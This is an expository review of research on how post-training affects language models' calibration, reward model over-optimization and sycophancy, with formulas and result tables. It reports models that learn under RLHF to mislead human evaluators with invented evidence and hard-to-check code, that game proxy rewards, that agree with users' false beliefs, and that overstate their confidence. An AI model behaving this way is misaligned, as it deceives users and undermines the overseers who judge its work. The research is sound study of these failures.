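Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models tend to be well calibrated even though nobody trains them for it. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on a large group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, the average next-token loss is

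$$-0.6 \log 0.7 - 0.4 \log 0.3 = 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, and any other value gives a higher loss. Training to predict text therefore pushes the model's confidence towards its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. One such adjustment is to make every phrasing of the favourite answer less likely whenever that answer's total probability is 70%. The rest of their argument is less certain. They assume that pretraining finds all such improvements that are easy to learn, and that these are easy to learn only when the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how often it would give each answer. A model can probably predict this when asked for a capital city but not when asked to do a long calculation.

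Reward-based training has no such built-in pressure. Take a model that starts out calibrated on these questions, with a probability of 60% on its favourite answer, and give it a reward of 1 for each right answer. If it cannot tell which of its favourites are wrong, and it gives the favourite with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Expected reward is highest when the model gives its most likely answer every time ($q = 1$). A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ limits the change. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. Its probability rises from 60% to 92% with $\beta = 0.1$, and to almost 100% with $\beta = 0.01$, but it is still right only 60% of the time. The developer sees an improvement because a single sampled answer is now right more often, 58% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, up from 52%.

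The reward in RLHF reflects what people prefer, which adds another gap between a model's confidence and the truth. The theory from Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR to be calibrated, but they don't claim that these models must be miscalibrated.

### Tests of base and post-trained models

To check these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and measured agreement among them. The models answered with a word or phrase, with a full sentence or, for mathematics, with written reasoning followed by an answer. Each combination of model, question set and answer style counted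 as one test, and there were more than 650 tests.

Base models that answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. In both groups, more accurate models were not generally better calibrated.

Most of these comparisons cover all of post-training at once, but the one for Zephyr separates the stages. The base model and the version with only SFT were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since pretraining and SFT use the same loss, but the comparison covers only one model family and tests DPO rather than RLHF.

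Written reasoning disturbed calibration in a different direction, leaving base models underconfident on mathematics problems. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem reach one answer and the rest scatter over many others. If the most common answer in such cases is nearly always right, a confidence of 60% is far too low, and training that makes the attempts agree more could improve calibration. Post-trained models that reasoned were still underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on competition problems.

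The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on when one measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but that its confidence separated correct from incorrect attempts more clearly once it had committed to a line of reasoning. After SFT on a teacher's reasoning, the confidence of correct and incorrect attempts could overlap, perhaps because they all followed similar patterns.

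### Early evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models on a wide range of multiple-choice questions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when the prompt listed the lettered options before it answered. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

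"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also briefly tests models trained with Anthropic's RLHF process. These looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three separate sets of questions. This temperature changes probabilities of 95% and 5% to 76% and 24%, for example, without changing which option ranks higher. RLHF had therefore preserved much of the information about which answers were doubtful and had mainly exaggerated the differences in probability between options.

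The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests one way this could happen. If the reward rises with the logarithm of the reference probability, so that $r = c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the optimum is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

This is the reference distribution at a lower temperature. If $c = 1.5\beta$, the exponent is 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. A reward that also depends on something else, such as tone, distorts the probabilities in ways that no single temperature can undo. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause this kind of distortion.

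In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which researchers still often cite, OpenAI also wrote that RLHF had made the model less calibrated. Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

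In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about the cause: SFT generally made calibration worse, and RLHF on top of it caused no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on instructions and measured ECE on predicting ordinary text, completing names in Wikipedia passages and answering multiple-choice questions.

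SFT on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than SFT on an equal number of examples written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because the Alpaca examples are much more alike. Calibration also got worse with each further pass through the training data in almost every version of the experiment.

This need not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, even though SFT uses the next-token loss. That loss rewards calibration only on the kind of text the model trains on, and only while the model still predicts new examples well. After several passes through a small dataset, a model can memorize the responses, become nearly certain of each one, and carry this certainty over to new questions. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same explanation for overconfident image classifiers, which developers often keep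 training after the loss on new data has started to rise.

Zhu and colleagues' RLHF experiment was a weak test of whether RLHF harms calibration. The model had already lost calibration during SFT, so RLHF had less to damage. GPT-4, rather than people, had ranked the responses for the reward model. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their SFT experiments showed that LoRA greatly reduces the harm to calibration, so it may have protected the model during reinforcement learning too.

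However, Anthropic's early RLHF models were poorly calibrated even though they had no supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning was therefore probably the main cause, though context distillation may have contributed.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B trained with SFT and with DPO on identical data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse, as did reinforcement learning. In each DPO pair, the preferred response was correct and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty string. The pairs contain no human judgements and no information about which wrong answers are plausible, so the experiment tests the DPO objective rather than the effect of people's preferences.

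*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares SFT with RLVR (using the GRPO algorithm). GRPO improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. When the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting model, they found too little variation in confidence for reinforcement learning to use. Reinforcement learning can only make existing responses more likely, and hardly any of these expressed moderate confidence.

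SFT can therefore damage or repair calibration, depending on the data and the length of training. Rewarding correct or preferred answers pushes the model towards certainty unless the developer also rewards accurate confidence.

### The effect of the chat template

Chat templates reduce variety even when a model's parameters stay the same, so they might also affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It compared the probabilities the models gave all four options with how often each option was right. The table gives the ECE.

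| | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that post-training roughly tripled average ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193, and that the chat template raised it to 0.220. They give these increases as 13.1% and 2.74%, meaning percentage points. The template therefore caused about a sixth of the total increase. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same steps. They call the main cause "instruction tuning", but they use the term for all the training between the base model and the released one, so the result cannot settle whether SFT or RLHF is responsible.

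The template had a larger effect in a study of confident errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about 22,000 factual questions, many about obscure people and things. They counted an answer as a confident error if it was wrong and the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. The next table shows the share of answers at or above this threshold that were wrong.

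| | Confident errors: base | Confident errors: post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong: base | Share wrong: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

When the base models were at least 95% confident, they were right about 97% of the time. The post-trained models were that confident in many more answers, both right and wrong, and a much larger share of those answers were wrong. Their overall accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower, which accounts for some of the rise in ECE.

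Huang and colleagues also gave three of the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models. Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 864 after post-training with the plain prompt and 1,630 with the chat template. The template therefore accounts for 49% of the increase, compared with 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for the Llama model. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the parameters account for most of the extra errors, but their counts support this only for Mistral.

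The measure of confidence may explain part of this. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so easily predicted words raise it. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence have a probability of 100% and the tenth, which might be the name that matters, has a probability of only 60%, the answer still scores 0.95. If the chat template led the models to answer in fuller sentences, it would have increased the number of confident errors without raising the probability of the tokens that state the facts.

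### Better calibration with less useful confidence

Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia had trained further with RLHF. They sampled 16 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.5 and used agreement among the responses as the measure of confidence. They measured calibration with the root-mean-square calibration error, which gives more weight than ECE does to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

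The RLHF model was slightly better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.325 compared with 0.365. But its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Both can happen together because calibration error measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy. A model that reports 78% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if 78% of its answers are right.

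The RLHF model's probabilities were also less consistent with one another, and this consistency is what philosophers and statisticians mean by coherence. Matta and colleagues tested it with two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. If a model is 80% sure who the director is and 50% sure of that person's birthplace, it should be 40% sure of its answer to the full question. The RLHF model deviated from this rule by 15% more on average.

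This comparison may not show the effect of RLHF on a base model. The researchers name Llama 3.1 70B as the baseline, but their appendix gives the same scores for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. If the appendix names the right model, the comparison is between two models with different post-training. Each task also had only 200 questions, and the baseline's confidence was already a poor guide to which answers were right.

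Huang and colleagues found a similar loss. A score based on how much the meanings of sampled answers varied had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer all ten times in 68% of cases. But post-training does not always have this effect. Matta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.825 for agreement among samples from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters.

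### Should an assistant's answers vary with its doubt?

A developer might reasonably want some of this change. Suppose an assistant gives a claim a well-calibrated 80% chance of being true. If it answers "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest, it is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a user who asks once sees no sign of doubt. If it always answers "probably", it leans the right way 80% of the time and the user knows how far to trust it. By these measures, an assistant should give the same answer in every sample and put its doubt into words.

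A high token probability is not always evidence of overconfidence. If the model writes "probably" every time, the probability of that word is close to 100%, but the word means only that the statement is likely. Tests that score only a multiple-choice letter or a short factual answer exclude such qualifications.

The argument has two limits. First, developers can get consistent answers from any model by sampling at temperature 0, which leaves the underlying probabilities available to software that needs them, whereas training that removes the variation may also remove that information. Second, the argument justifies the loss of calibrated samples only if the confidence the model states in words is accurate, meaning that about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely are true.

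### How accurate stated confidence is

RLHF could make a model's stated confidence better or worse calibrated, depending on what the raters reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. They also cite a 2025 finding that reward models used with PPO often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct, which would train a language model to sound sure.

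In their own tests, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each of the four MMLU options separately and asked how likely it was to be correct, as a percentage. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models with a chat template. These errors were large partly because three quarters of the options were wrong, and many models gave high percentages to right and wrong options alike. The post-trained models' ECE was only 0.29 when the researchers instead asked whether an option was correct and used the probability the models assigned to the word "true".

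The percentages also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When the prompt presented an option as the model's own earlier reply, the model's stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher than when the prompt presented the same option as the user's. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points. The researchers call this an ownership bias and suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. However, the researchers had inserted all four options as the model's replies, so most were not answers it would have chosen itself.

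Small models' stated confidence is often nearly uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Some larger models do much better. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known texts and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right. The researchers scored them with the Brier score:

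$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives a score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 scored better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so post-training does not inevitably cause overconfidence.

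One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105, nearly the same as the best models. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence estimates, so test-takers with similar scores can differ in how well they judge their own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence for every answer. Varying its estimates improved that score by 0.04. The person was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 in the same way, so varying the estimates improved the score by 0.10. The person's confidence was therefore more informative, though one volunteer is little basis for a general comparison.

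Results on harder research tasks are less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or higher for almost all its answers. Under normal conditions, it gave 123 answers in this range, with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. When the researchers made the evidence harder to find, 118 of its 123 answers were still in this range, with an average confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% of those 118 were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more levels of confidence.

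An assistant that says it is 98% sure but is right 83% of the time is too overconfident to justify giving up calibrated samples. These tests cannot show how much of the error comes from RLHF, because none compares the large commercial models with their base or SFT-only versions. They do show that stated confidence varies widely between post-trained models, from Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence to GPT-5.6 Sol's near certainty.

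## When further training makes answers more convincing but not more correct

Users who can't rely on a model's stated confidence have to judge the answer itself. The people whose comparisons train a reward model must do the same, and they sometimes judge wrongly. The reward model then learns an imperfect copy of their judgement. Training a language model to raise its reward model score improves the responses at first, but later gains in the score come increasingly from the reward model's errors, and quality falls, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries.

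### The over-optimization curve

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They used PPO without a KL penalty to train a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

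As the model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell along this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the SFT model, in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues fitted the constants $a$ and $b$, which they call $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the data. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

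For example, if $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.25$, a KL divergence of 49 gives $d = 7$ and a gain of $7 \times (0.6 - 0.25 \times 1.946)$, or about 0.79. The model did better earlier in training, because the gain peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. With these values, the peak is a gain of 1.01 at a KL divergence of about 16. The gain falls back to zero at a divergence of about 122.

Larger reward models had nearly the same $a$ but a smaller $b$. If $b$ falls from 0.25 to 0.20 in the example, the peak gain rises from 1.01 to 1.48, and the language model reaches it at a divergence of 55 instead of 16. A larger reward model therefore lets training go further before the gold score starts to fall. More comparisons also helped once there were at least about 2,000, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Making the language model larger hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

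Models trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, and $X$ is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected true gain of

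$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true score, each point gained on the proxy reflects a true gain of 0.75 of a point on average. The proxy overstates the improvement, but more optimization still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped being useful.

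In one example, Gao and colleagues use best-of-N sampling with a small proxy on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, described as a structural vulnerability that lets water into its cavity. The gold model scored this wrong answer slightly above the sponge, 0.55 to 0.48, so the gold score was an imperfect measure of correctness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

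### Newer models and other methods

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. The gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. By that formula, another gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion. A formula with $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so it is clearer that the growth is slow than exactly what form it takes.

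Aouad and colleagues' theory also puts the largest useful KL divergence from the reference model at about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That is about 13 for 300,000 comparisons. But they tested best-of-N sampling and reweighted samples, not models trained by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same gain, so 13 isn't a practical limit for an RLHF run.

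DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before these methods finish their first pass through the data. The survey adds that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

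*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. In a medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had reached 72%.

### Human evaluators and wrong answers

In these experiments, a model or a rubric supplied the true score. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF makes people worse at recognizing errors.

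In one task, the model had to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human answers and arguments, then ran PPO separately with two reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on people's evaluations of such arguments. The other was general and trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models.

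The other task was to write programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators instead. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so during training a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's judgements.

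Human evaluators judged responses to 250 questions and 250 programming problems from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each response. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming problems, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

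| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Mistaken judgements, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. The last row covers only problems that both models got wrong, so a change in which problems the model solved cannot explain the rise in approval there. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

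Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. The readers used their full three minutes for both models. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes when judging the model after RLHF, so the increase didn't come from just a few people who were easily misled.

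The evaluators' comments suggest that greater coherence removed clues they had used to find errors. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the error away. Afterwards, it defended the wrong answer throughout. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF it was often irrelevant, while afterwards it included plausible statistics.

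The programs misled people in nearly the opposite way, by becoming harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of those tests. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

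### A control with a better reward

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness, which the model earned only by choosing the right answer or passing all the tests. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after ordinary RLHF. Their approval rose only slightly or fell. Whether reinforcement learning misleads people therefore probably depends on what it rewards.

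For the questions, however, the control both made the reward more accurate and stopped it from depending on the argument. The model was no longer rewarded for writing convincing arguments, and evaluators often found its arguments too weak to decide either way. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether rewarding both correct answers and good arguments would mislead people.

The ordinary reward may also have been unusually easy to exploit. In describing their training data, the researchers list the question, the options and the argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Many chatbot users are in a similar position, since they rate answers without looking up the sources.

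The study used models with about 7 billion parameters and gave evaluators strict time limits, so its percentages may not apply to larger models or evaluators with more time. It also tested whether a probe could detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activations. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

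### Sycophancy

A response can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

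Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes this worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and each response either agrees or corrects it. At the optimum of the RLHF objective,

$$\frac{P^*(\text{agrees})}{P^*(\text{corrects})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agrees})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{corrects})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

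If the reference model agrees with the falsehood 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.1 higher than every correction, the optimal policy agrees 40% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 65% at $\beta = 0.05$. If the reference model never agrees, the optimal policy never does either.

The kind of response with the higher average reward does not always become more common. Suppose a model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. All corrections score 0.5, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the most charming 10% score 1. Corrections then average 0.5 and agreeing responses average 0.1. At $\beta = 1$, agreement falls from 20% to 15%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 79%, because a small $\beta$ gives the few highest-scoring responses most of the weight. Light training against a reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy while heavier training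 against the same reward model increases it.

To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts, though the researchers had instructed the model to agree or correct, and its spontaneous responses might have scored differently. As N grew, best-of-N sampling chose more sycophantic answers on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic ones on the rest. Over the whole set, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT version.

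Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the last fraction in the formula, or 0.27 for the charming responses at $\beta = 0.1$. This would hold agreement at the reference model's 20%. They did not train a model this way, and the method would work only if agreement could be detected reliably.

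### Sycophancy before preference training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also make models sycophantic, before any preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each training stage on three sycophancy benchmarks. After SFT, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a benchmark that measures whether models flatter or validate users who ask for advice, scores rose by 27 to 35 points during SFT and by at most 4 points during preference training.

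The preference stages of these models used DPO or a related method, and none of the models went through reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. OLMo 3's SFT examples also came from other post-trained models, which may themselves have been sycophantic. The results are good evidence that developers can't remove sycophancy by fixing the preference stage alone, but they don't test RLHF's own contribution to sycophancy.

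The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, even base models deferred to it, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. When someone simply objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base version.

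Yao and colleagues measure how far a user's claim moves a model separately from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a base model's log-probability for the right answer is 1 higher than for the wrong one, and a user's claim shifts the difference by 1.5 toward the wrong answer, so the model changes its answer. If the initial lead is 3 after post-training and the same claim shifts it by 2, the model keeps its answer even though the claim now influences it more. Since post-training usually makes models more certain, counting changed answers can miss a growing tendency to defer to users.

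Yang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. In their test of factual answers under pressure, the base models changed their answers more often than the SFT models. But that test used a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with citations, and a judge model graded free-form answers, whereas Yao and colleagues' objection contained no argument. A base model may continue a persuasive text by agreeing with it, yet not tend to change its answer when someone merely asks whether it is sure.

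Calibration tests may not reveal sycophancy either. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and found no significant change in its calibration, though the model did not readily learn to do this.

### The number of RLHF steps

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) saved copies of Anthropic's models after 50 steps of RLHF and at every hundredth step up to 1,000. Comparing these copies shows how different properties changed within one training run.

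With more RLHF steps, the largest model (175 billion parameters) relied less on stereotypes when a question didn't contain enough information for an answer. The improvement was greatest when the model was told to give an unbiased answer. In another test, the model was told to ignore race while advising a law professor on whether to admit a student. After 50 steps, it was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. The difference disappeared at about 600 steps, but by 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to recommend the Black student.

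The researchers also asked the model to fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. With longer training, the model tended to put all the probability on either "his" or "her". Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the fall in output entropy that extended RLHF tends to cause. At 50 steps, the model could closely match real employment statistics when asked to. The step count that gives the least stereotyping may therefore be too high for fair admissions advice or varied pronouns.

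For quality itself, the over-optimization curve gives a rough idea of the cost of training too long. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks after $s$ steps, the share of the peak gain that remains after $xs$ steps is

$$\frac{R(x\,d_{\text{peak}})}{R(d_{\text{peak}})} = x\,(1 - \log x)$$

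whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Training for twice as long as necessary leaves 61% of the gain, and training for 2.7 times as long leaves none. The developer would see only a rising proxy score throughout.

### Is the reward at fault, or RLHF?

One reply is that these faults come from the reward signal, and that RLHF with a better reward would be harmless. Wen and colleagues' control supports this, as does their programming experiment, where the misleading reward came from two tests, not a learned reward model. Shapira and colleagues likewise conclude that optimization can amplify a bias but does not create it.

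Training on an imperfect reward doesn't always make responses worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so optimizing the proxy does no harm. Whether training does harm depends on whether the errors favour responses that it can make more common.

The reply is right about the cause, but that doesn't help developers much, because learning a reward from fallible people is part of RLHF. Gao and colleagues' proxies failed even with perfectly consistent labels from the gold model, and Aouad and colleagues found that extra comparisons bring slowly diminishing gains. Developers also choose how hard to optimize, and the same biased reward does little damage at a large $\beta$ or after a few hundred steps but a lot at a small $\beta$ or after thousands.

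### Coherence as a sign of quality

Coherence is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers are coherent more often than wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and before RLHF 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones are coherent. A coherent answer then has a 64% chance of being right. If RLHF raises these shares to 98% and 95% without making the model more accurate, that chance falls to 51%. Incoherent answers are still more likely to be wrong than right, but they now make up only 3.5% of all answers, down from 30%.

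An expert style can stop being evidence that an answer is correct in the same way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained against a proxy reward that was not learned from human preferences. The model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon.

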